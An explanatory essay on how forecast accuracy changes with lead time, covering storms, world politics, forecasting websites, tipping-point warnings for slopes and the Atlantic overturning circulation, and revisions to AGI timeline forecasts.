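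As lead time shortens, forecasts of a storm's strength improve much less than forecasts of its position. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error in wind speed fell from 20.4 knots at five days to 5.9 at twelve hours, a factor of about 3.5, compared with 8 for position. In the eastern Pacific, the wind speed error hardly changed between three days ahead (10.5 knots) and two (10.1).

### World politics

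In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He reproduced an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. In that project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had volunteers forecast world events and called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

The chart measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the forecaster always ranked the pair correctly. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before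 closing, both groups were almost always right.

Muehlhauser notes that this suggests superforecasters' accuracy might decline only slowly at still longer lead times, but he adds that nobody can know. Most of the project's forecasts had lead times of one to six months. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year could contribute to the 375-day figure, and those may have been unusual. The statistic also doesn't measure calibration, so a forecaster who halved every probability would get the same score.

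In an earlier project, Tetlock had asked experts about developments up to 25 years ahead, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise as a share of its budget. When he published the results in 2005, very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so he compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly for three to five years ahead. He later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that description.

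He also searched for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining reliable. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so it is hard to judge someone who was right half the time, which is a good result at 50% confidence but a terrible one at 90%. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster could do well by making only easy predictions. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Studies could seldom establish why some forecasters did better than others, and their results may not apply to other kinds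 of question.

A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the error after twenty years was around 4%. The 1960 doomsday formula, in which population eventually becomes infinite, gives about 6.9 billion for 2000, some 12% too high after forty years. A forecast of a slowly changing quantity can therefore be roughly right for decades and still be wrong about when the quantity will reach a given level.

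*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a later and better study of long lead times, and focuses on things that seldom change. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chance of events such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons, or its borders shifting, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with lead time on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

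Since such changes are rare, a few outcomes can decide the result. Tetlock and colleagues examined this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The study is good evidence that expert knowledge can remain useful over long periods, but it can't show how useful it usually is.

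### Easier questions at longer range

Public forecasting websites offer many more questions, though few with long lead times. An independent researcher analysed two of them, using about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 predictions from PredictionBook. The longest lead times were nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. The researcher gave each forecast a Brier score and compared the scores in three ways.

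| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Slightly worse at longer lead times | Slightly better at longer lead times |
| Short-running and long-running questions | No detectable difference | Slightly better on long-running questions |
| Earlier and later forecasts on the same question | Later forecasts better | Later forecasts better |

The differences in the first two rows are tiny. Across all forecasts, each extra year of lead time raised the Brier score by about 0.004 on Metaculus and lowered it by about 0.003 on PredictionBook. The PredictionBook result in the last row appeared only after the researcher excluded questions with fewer than ten predictions, a cut-off they called arbitrary. The Metaculus data also contain less information than you would expect from their number, because each point is the site's combined forecast at a given moment,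 which one new prediction hardly changes. The researcher later obtained the full Metaculus data and found much the same pattern.

People probably ask easier questions about the distant future, which would explain why forecasts at long lead times score no worse overall even though forecasts on the same question improve as the event approaches. For example, a website might ask who will win a football match next month and whether a stable country's borders will change within five years. Forecasts about the match might score 0.25 a month ahead and 0.20 on the day before, where lower scores are better. Forecasts about the borders might score 0.05 five years ahead and 0.01 on the last day. Forecasters improve on both questions, yet the five-year-ahead forecasts about the borders score much better than the month-ahead forecasts about the match. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's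 paradox.

The researcher also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than guessing 50%. Using one type of curve, the estimate was 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Using another, which fitted the data almost as well, it was 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook. These estimates differ too much to establish a limit. When Muehlhauser's review appeared, a former prediction-market trader objected more generally that any such curve depends on which questions people ask. It would be high and flat for questions about whether the sun will exist, and low and flat for coin tosses.

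### Deadlines that create the appearance of skill

A by-date question asks whether something will happen before a certain date. Forecasts on such questions can improve even if the forecaster learns nothing about when the event will happen.

Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake in any year, at a constant rate, and nobody has any skill at predicting the day. On 1 January, a website's users forecast whether there will be an earthquake before the end of the year. The best forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. In 53% of such years, 335 days pass without an earthquake. The best forecast for the remaining 30 days is then 5.5%, with an expected score of 0.052. In the other 47%, the earthquake has already occurred, so forecasters know the answer and the score is zero. The average expected score with 30 days left is therefore 0.028.

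| Days left | Forecast if there has been no earthquake | Expected score if there has been no earthquake | Expected score over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 180 | 29% | 0.206 | 0.145 |
| 90 | 16% | 0.132 | 0.079 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The score improves by a factor of nine between the first day and the last month, but the chance of an earthquake in the next 24 hours stays at 0.19%. The forecaster answers the question more accurately because less of the period it covers is still in the future. The statistic on the Good Judgment chart can improve for the same reason. Over many such years it would rise from 0.5 at the start to 0.97 with 30 days left, only because most of the earthquakes that were going to happen would already have happened.

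Keeping the window the same length removes the effect. If the question on the website every day is whether there will be an earthquake in the next 30 days, the forecast is always 5.5% and the expected score is always 0.052. A forecaster whose scores on that question improve before earthquakes, without getting worse at other times, has learned something about timing.

### Counting back from the end

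Websites often close a question as soon as the event happens. Measuring lead time back from the closing date can then make a forecaster with no skill look perceptive. Suppose a question asks each year whether an earthquake will happen before the year ends. In one year it happens at the end of June, and in another it never happens. Thirty days before the June earthquake, seven months of the year are left, so the forecast is 33%. Thirty days before the end of the year without one, the forecast is 5.5%. At the same lead time, the forecaster gives a six times higher probability in the year with the earthquake, but only because more of that year is left.

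Counting back only from events that happened causes a larger error. For example, a forecaster might raise every forecast from 20% to 80% as the deadline approaches, whatever the evidence, when only one in five of the events happens. Someone who studies only those that happened will see the Brier score improve from 0.64 to 0.04 and conclude that the forecaster anticipated them. Across all the questions, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.52. A collection of famous inventions has the same flaw if it leaves out predicted inventions that were never made.

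Longer windows can distort results in the other direction. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who knows that rate exactly can expect a Brier score of 0.05 on a five-year question, 0.09 on a ten-year question and 0.17 on a 25-year question. The score worsens even though the forecaster knows equally much in all three cases, because rare events are harder to rule out over a longer period. This could explain some of the decline in accuracy that Tetlock and colleagues describe, so their comparison of specialists with generalists on the same questions is more informative than the decline itself.

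### Which findings hold up

Nothing that happens on Wednesday can settle a forecast of Friday's temperature or of a storm's position on Friday. The fall in error between five days and one day ahead is therefore real, though its exact size may be affected because five-day forecasts can be checked only for storms that last long enough.

The near-perfect accuracy at the end of the Good Judgment chart is its least informative part, since the shrinking time left for events to happen could alone produce most of it. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters a year ahead is harder to explain this way, because both groups faced the same deadlines and little of the time on long questions had passed. Later on, part of the gap may come from superforecasters being more careful to lower their probabilities as time passes, a useful habit that requires no insight into the event.

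Forecasts on individual Metaculus and PredictionBook questions improved partly because forecasters learned more and partly because less time remained for the events to happen. The share due to each is unknown because the analysis did not separate questions about whether something would happen by a given date from the rest. The specialists' advantage over other forecasters on nuclear weapons is still a valid comparison, though it depends on a handful of countries.

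None of these records shows that forecasters get better at dating an event whose date is unknown. The storm and temperature forecasts were for known dates, and most of the political questions had deadlines. To test forecasters on unknown dates, researchers would have to ask repeatedly whether an event will happen within a window of fixed length, and include events that never happened. The longest record of reasonable quality covers 25 years, less than half the lead time of the 1960 doomsday forecast.

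### Are AI forecasters nearing a limit?

AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people, and in 2026 this led to a debate about how much better anyone could do. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, expects AI to level off at or slightly above the human level. For American football, the markets' errors were only 3% lower than those of a simple statistical model, and for films' box-office takings they were 6% lower. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, because outcomes depend on details too small or chaotic for any forecaster to track.

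Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans instead. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that football is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, and the market's error was still only slightly smaller than the simple model's, at 13.0 points compared with 13.5.

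Alexander's better evidence comes from politics. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 lower than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions in the comparison are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat a similar baseline by 0.13. People can therefore predict politics better than football, and any limit taken directly from the football figures is wrong. But the comparison doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be.

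Alexander estimates that room using a scale on which random guessing scores about −20, an average person 0, the best AI forecasting system 30, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He then supposes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as other advances improved on what came before them. AI would score 56 if its gain matched that of prediction markets over simple models, and 65 if it matched that of the best human team over ordinary professionals. A comparison with chess programs, which can now beat top players even after giving up more than two pawns, suggests 85.

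These scores imply modest changes in forecasts. When a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the ideal AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. If the AI is calibrated, its expected Brier score on such questions would be 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. Astral Codex Ten presents the estimates as rough, and they rest on analogies to activities such as chess, which don't determine how predictable a war is.

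The scale also combines questions with different lead times into one number, so it can't show whether AI is extending the range of useful forecasts or only improving them at short range. Weather models have both extended the range and improved short-range forecasts, but unevenly. Alexander suggests that some distant questions may be more predictable than they seem. For example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve almost no irreducible uncertainty, he thinks, because someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could work it out. That person would also have to foresee the discoveries and political decisions of the next 24 years, and no AI forecaster has yet had a question resolve after close to that long.

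## Do transitions give away their date?

Researchers who study tipping points have begun to test forecasts of events that have no scheduled date, mostly with simulated systems. A tipping point is a threshold at which a slight change in the pressure on a system moves it abruptly from one stable state to another. The view that a trend can be used to date a distant transition has its best theoretical support for tipping points, because as a system nears one, its response to small disturbances should change measurably, even while its average state looks much the same.

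### Critical slowing down

A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. It behaves like a ball in a bowl that is slowly flattening. Small random knocks push the ball up the sides, and it takes longer and longer to roll back, until eventually it doesn't return at all.

The speed of recovery is called the return rate, α. If α is 0.5 per month, e^(−0.5), or 61%, of any displacement is left after a month. At the tipping point, α reaches zero and displacements no longer fade.

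Researchers can't push an ocean current and time its recovery, so they estimate α from natural fluctuations. When displacements fade more slowly, two early-warning signals appear. The correlation between consecutive measurements rises towards 1, because much of each displacement remains at the next measurement. The variance also grows in proportion to 1/α, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

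| Return rate (per month) | Time for half of a displacement to fade | Correlation between one month and the next | Variance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 35 months | 0.98 | 25 |

Researchers estimate the date by extending the trend in α, the system's return rate, to zero. Most studies assume that the tipping point is a fold, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), if the pressure on the system rises steadily, the square of α falls in a straight line as the fold approaches. For example, if α was 0.5 in 1950 and 0.4 in 1980, its square fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and at that pace it would reach zero in 2033.

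At another common kind of tipping point, the Hopf bifurcation, the system starts to oscillate instead of settling down. In that case α itself falls in a straight line, and the same two measurements give a date of 2100. A forecaster therefore has to know what kind of tipping point lies ahead, and can't learn that from the two measurements.

Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions for the method to work. The system must pass slowly through a point where a stable state loses its stability. The random disturbances must be small and simple. The data must be good and frequent enough to estimate the return rate. Finally, the system must already be close enough to the tipping point for the simple formula to hold, and the pressure on it must change slowly and in a consistent direction. They add that it is often unclear how to check these conditions in a real system.

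### Detecting an approach is easier than dating it

Zhang, Kuehn and Hallerberg (2015), in *Predictability of Critical Transitions*, ran two simple simulated systems through a very large number of transitions. At each step they asked whether a transition would come a set number of steps later, so their test counted false alarms as well as hits. In both systems, every early-warning signal they tried performed better at shorter lead times. In one system, the best signal was already useful 800 steps before a transition, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signals calculated from very short stretches of data did little better than chance.

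This is good evidence that a system can reveal how near a transition is, because the forecasts did not benefit from an approaching deadline. But both systems had the kind of tipping point the signals are designed to detect. If random disturbances are strong compared with the drift, they can push a system into its other state well before it reaches the threshold. Zhang and colleagues consider such jumps very difficult, if not impossible, to predict, which makes them like inventions that supposedly arrive without warning.

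*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) introduces TIPMOC, a more recent method that separates detecting a transition from dating it. TIPMOC needs only the variance, measured repeatedly as the pressure on a system rises. After each measurement, a computer fits a straight line and a power law to the record so far. The power law becomes infinite at some future level of pressure, much as population does in the doomsday equation. If the power law fits clearly better three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and predicts that the system will tip at the level where the curve becomes infinite.

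Masuda ran 100 simulations of each of seven set-ups that approach a tipping point, and the method detected the approach in 93 to 100 of the runs for each set-up. It raised no alarm in 200 simulations of two systems that never tip. In one of those systems the variance grew in a straight line, which can easily mislead a test that looks only for a rising trend.

The predicted tipping points were much less reliable. Masuda counted a prediction as close if it missed by at most a tenth of the distance from the starting level to the true tipping point. Between 21% and 91% of predictions were that close, depending on the set-up. Early alarms had the worst predictions. In a system that tips at a pressure of about 3.08, alarms raised below 2.4 predicted tipping points far below the true one. When the knocks were correlated over time and the measurements were unevenly spaced, the method still detected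 99% of approaches, but only 32% of its predictions were close.

Even an exact prediction of this kind gives only a level of pressure, and turning it into a date requires knowing how fast the pressure will rise. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, because there is little experimental evidence that variance grows this way near real tipping points.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, are more optimistic about predicting when a transition will happen. They use reservoir computing, a form of machine learning in which most of a network's connections are random and fixed, and only the output layer is trained. They train a network on one stretch of the record at a time, calculate how stable the trained network is, and extend the trend in stability to the tipping point. In four simulated systems, the predicted dates were accurate once the lead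 time was below a certain limit.

A forecaster facing a real transition can't use that limit directly, because the lead time is still unknown. The definition of an "ultra-early" prediction has the same problem, because it requires a small error, and the error is also unknown beforehand.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on eight real records, including a power grid before it failed and the end of a warm period about 34 million years ago. It gave the best or nearly the best warnings of the methods they compared. But all eight records end in a transition, so they can't show how often the method would warn of a transition that never comes. Li and colleagues left out stretches with large disturbances from some of the noisier records.

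Results on past transitions depend heavily on the choice of signal. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) says an earlier analysis gave "an excellent prediction" for the end of that warm period, but in Li and colleagues' comparison, variance failed to warn of the same transition. With enough signals, filters and thresholds to choose from, a researcher who knows when a transition happened can usually find a combination that would have predicted it.

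False alarms matter a lot when transitions are rare. Suppose a method gives a warning before 90% of transitions, and also in 10% of the decades that don't end in one. If one decade in fifty ends in a transition, only about 16% of the warnings are correct.

### Slopes that speed up before they fail

Geologists often have a more direct sign, because many slopes accelerate before they collapse. In the late 1980s the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a relation between the speed and acceleration of material that is about to fail, and applied it to volcanic eruptions too. In its most common form, one divided by the speed falls at a constant rate and reaches zero when the material fails. If a slope creeps 1 cm a day, and ten days later 2 cm a day, one divided by the speed has halved in ten days, so the slope should fail in another ten.

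In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues applied a friction model to the 1963 Vaiont landslide in Italy. The model gave good predictions of the time of failure up to 20 days before the collapse, although the researchers made these predictions decades later, knowing the outcome. The model also has a stable regime, in which a slope can speed up without heading for collapse, so acceleration alone does not show that a collapse is coming.

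The form of the acceleration can also change as the event approaches. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) examines a slope at Preonzo in Switzerland that collapsed on 15 May 2012. The slope's speed grew as one divided by a power of the time left, with an exponent of about 1.88 in the early stage and 0.49 in the final stage. Under such a law, the time left equals the exponent times the speed, divided by the acceleration. A forecaster who kept using 1.88 in the final stage would have overestimated the time left by a factor of nearly four. According to the study, the collapse became predictable at the break between the two stages, and the ground moved in a similar two-stage way before the eruption of Mount St Helens.

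### Good fits and wrong dates

Extending the trend is the weakest step in all these methods. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, point out that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that a trend will continue to a tipping point. They simulated a system under rising pressure, which crossed the threshold in about half of the runs. Then they tested whether the trend in stability could predict if the system would tip within a given window. It could when the threshold was near and the window was short, but even in this idealised case, the skill dropped quickly for earlier predictions and longer windows.

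They also simulated cases that violated the method's assumptions. In one, the pressure rose towards the threshold and then fell back. The system was losing stability as the pressure rose, so the measured trend was correct, but extending it from near the peak predicted a transition that never came. In another, the process that recovered most slowly was unrelated to the approaching threshold, and it hid the trend until shortly before the transition. In a third, a small transition came before a larger one, and no trend from before the small transition could predict the date of the larger one.

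One transition can also cause another. Suppose the slow collapse of an ice sheet pushes a faster-changing ocean current over its threshold. Ashwin and colleagues show that a useful warning about the current may then come only while the ice sheet is collapsing, even if the warming that caused both had been building for much longer.

All of this assumes that the system keeps up with the pressure on it. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) simulates a system that lags behind. The pressure crosses the threshold halfway through the simulation, but the system stays near its old state for a while. Across 10,000 runs, the variance and correlation rise sharply only just before the system leaves that state, long after the pressure crossed the threshold. Climate researchers have one record instead of 10,000, and removing the record's underlying trend weakens the signal further. A signal this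 late might help to date the collapse itself, but to prevent the collapse, people would have to reverse the pressure quickly, because holding it steady would no longer be enough.

Lohmann also describes a "catch-22" in using early-warning signals. They are attractive because they seem to work without a detailed model of the system, but the same slowing down can precede a catastrophic collapse or a minor rearrangement, and researchers need a detailed model to tell which one to expect.

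### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north and returns colder water south at depth. Fresh water from rivers and melting ice can weaken it. A weaker AMOC carries less salt north, which may weaken it further. This feedback is a plausible reason for the AMOC to have a tipping point.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when the circulation would reach its tipping point. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, after subtracting twice the global average warming. They calculated the variance and correlation over a moving 50-year window, and both have been above the range expected of a stable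 circulation since about 1970. They then assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold under pressure that has risen linearly since some unknown year, and looked for the values that best matched the record. Their preprint gives a date of 2057, with a 95% range from 2034 to 2128.

The range comes from simulating 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimating the date from each. It therefore covers uncertainty in the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the tipping point is of another kind or that the pressure won't keep rising in a straight line. Even if the model is right on both points, the range is 94 years wide for an event that was then 34 years away.

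The record also barely reaches the period when a warning is possible. With Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitted values, a 50-year window can reliably show a rise in variance only from about 47 years before the tipping point. From about 16 years before, random jumps are likely to happen before the tipping point does, which makes the signal useless. If the tipping point is in 2057, the usable period is roughly 2010 to 2041, but the last full window in their data is centred on 1995. They describe the conditions for early warning as marginally fulfilled.

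Other reasonable choices move the date much further. In 2024 Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions behind this kind of estimate and obtained dates from 2050 to 8065. Li and colleagues applied reservoir computing to temperature and salinity records from 1900 to 2024 and got a date of about 2064. Using only the trend since 1996, they got a date before 2050.

*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) reaches a similar date by a different method. According to a physical indicator in climate models, the circulation begins to collapse at about 2.5 °C of global warming, which the world could reach around 2060. An earlier estimate of the threshold was 4 °C. At the 0.29 °C per decade implied by the 2060 date, warming would rise from about 1.5 °C today to 4 °C around 2110. The date therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which better measurements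 of the warming can't determine.

The closeness of the dates 2057, 2060 and 2064 is weak evidence that they are right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the same source of sea surface temperatures as Li and colleagues, and both teams extended a trend in stability to zero. The third date depends on future emissions as well as on the models.

Researchers also disagree about what the temperatures show. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) challenges the idea that the circulation has weakened. A better substitute for the current's strength might not resolve this disagreement, since Lohmann notes that in several models the strength itself gives no early-warning signal before a collapse. Researchers may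 need to measure something else.

The Atlantic overturning circulation might also collapse in stages, a possibility examined in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025). A genuine signal could then precede only a regional change. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a study that used a simple model to estimate a 15% probability of a partial collapse over the next 100 years. They favour forecasts like this, which give a probability for a fixed period, because people can eventually check them. They also say that a trend in stability cannot show when a transition is likely within that period.

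### Where nearness shows

A slope fitted with sensors meets the conditions for dating a transition much better than the Atlantic does. Geologists broadly understand why it moves. Gravity pulls on it steadily, although heavy rain can interfere. Instruments can measure its speed many times while it accelerates, so a forecaster can notice when the pattern of acceleration changes and correct the predicted date.

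The Atlantic circulation does not fully meet any of these conditions. Its feedback is plausible, but researchers don't know whether it leads to a fold, another kind of tipping point or a series of smaller changes. Greenhouse gases are changing the climate faster than the deep ocean responds, and future emissions depend on political decisions. Direct measurements cover about two decades of a process that may take more than a century. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) acknowledges that such short records may or may not contain early signs of a collapse.

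Slopes also fail often enough for geologists to test a method on many of them, including some that sped up and then stopped. Nobody has measured an earlier collapse of the Atlantic circulation under human-caused warming, so forecasters have no comparable cases to check their dates against. Even at Vaiont, where the model worked well, the good predictions began only 20 days before the slope failed.

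## Have forecasts of human-level AI narrowed?

Nobody can yet compare a predicted date for human-level AI with the actual date. But many people have published forecasts and revised them several times, so one can check whether they have become more precise. Public discussion often confuses three changes: the predicted date moving closer, each forecaster's range narrowing, and forecasters coming to agree.

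Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Someone who trusts them equally would forecast a mean date of 2040 with, by the law of total variance, a variance of 25 + 100 = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11 years. If both forecasters move their dates five years earlier, this standard deviation stays the same. If both become certain of their own dates, it falls only to 10 years, because most of the variance comes from their disagreement. If they both settle on 2040 without becoming surer, it falls to 5. An outsider therefore gains more from the forecasters agreeing than from each becoming surer, provided they agree because of evidence and not because they copied each other.

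A forecast's range can also narrow in years without narrowing relative to the time left. If the range shrinks from 20 years to 10 while the time left falls from 40 years to 20, it is still half the time left. Most of the improvement from Charlemagne to 1960 in the doomsday paper was of this kind.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 published dates for human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common. (Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's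 life expectancy.)

Two-thirds of the experts' dates fell outside the 16-to-25-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster inside it weak evidence that experts prefer that range. Repeatedly predicting "twenty years" isn't necessarily a mistake, since a constant 5% chance of arrival each year gives an expected wait of 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012. Still, the collection contains little evidence that experts knew more than anyone else about the date.

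Ray Kurzweil has not changed his dates. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 AI would do anything a human can and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted a "singularity", a profound expansion of human intelligence by machines, in about 2045. He kept both dates in a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). By then the lead time of the first prediction had fallen from 30 years to five, as it would for a scheduled event. But Kurzweil gave no range in the interview, and he added that it would probably happen sooner than 2029. In that case, his forecast had changed, because 2029 was no longer his median.

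The later date also depends on a threshold that no observation can correct. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation. He expected each year's new computers to match the capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s, and to exceed it a billion times by the mid-2040s. He dated the singularity to the second point, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why the first would not be disruptive enough. On the same growth curve, a threshold of a thousand times human capacity would make the date eight or nine years earlier.

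### The date came closer, then wavered

The most detailed public record of revisions comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon takes over its own development. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes the change from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

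| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median (years left) | Lifland's median (years left) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 (8) | 2060 (39) | 31 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 (3½) | 2038 (14½) | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 (3) | 2031 (6) | 3 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 (5) | Start of 2035 (9) | 4 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 (3) | Mid-2033 (7) | 4 years |

Both expected AGI much sooner in 2024 than they had a few years earlier. Since then, Kokotajlo's expected wait has hardly shortened, from about three and a half years in January 2024 to about three years in April 2026.

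Several newspapers overstated the 2025 revisions by comparing the year in the scenario's title, 2027, with a later median of 2030. The title year was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, not his median. His median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Some of the revisions came more from changes in the model than from events in the world. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier, partly because AI systems were mastering longer programming tasks faster than expected. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human would need, was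 doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

But Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an AI must handle to automate coding, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If the length AI can handle doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. His median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower requirement may account for a substantial part of the shift.

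Other forecasters who have published several dates mostly moved them in the same directions: earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he was preparing a video on why experts' dates were getting later when AI coding agents suddenly became much more useful. By July he expected AGI about a year sooner than he had before, a change he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely.

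These reversals count against the suspicion that forecasters are drifting in a direction they could have foreseen, which would be incoherent. They are also small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. The squares of Kokotajlo's changes, in years, from December 2022 to April 2026 add up to about 6. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 10 years should expect a total of 100 by the time the event occurs (strictly, this applies to the mean date, and these are medians). Kokotajlo's median had earlier fallen from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. Those squared changes total about 800, which fits a standard deviation of about 28 years. That much uncertainty is plausible for 2018, when he gave human-level AI only a 30% chance of arriving by 2040.

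### Who came to agree

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in 2026, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They work together and share a model. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because an argument Lifland had helped develop convinced him, and Lifland moved to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

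A forecasting tournament in 2022 measured agreement more directly. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed long-term risks in teams, with prizes for good written arguments. One question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts' rose by 35%.

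Only nine AI experts answered this question, so one or two people changing their minds could have produced the increase. The superforecasters' result is more reliable because more than 30 of them answered, but it can't reflect the event getting closer, because their typical median was 2060 and four months is about 1% of the wait. They presumably persuaded one another or shared information that was already available. These figures also measure disagreement between forecasters, not the width of each forecaster's own range.

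A better test is to ask the same people the same question again later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did this with a question about how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between the groups. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The forecasts did converge, but over only nine months, and the question was about AI's importance in 2040. People can agree on that and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

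The panel's dates for AGI are much later than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median moves to about 2057, if their probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. That is when the chance given the assumption reaches 62.5%, which makes the overall chance 50% (0.625 × 0.8).

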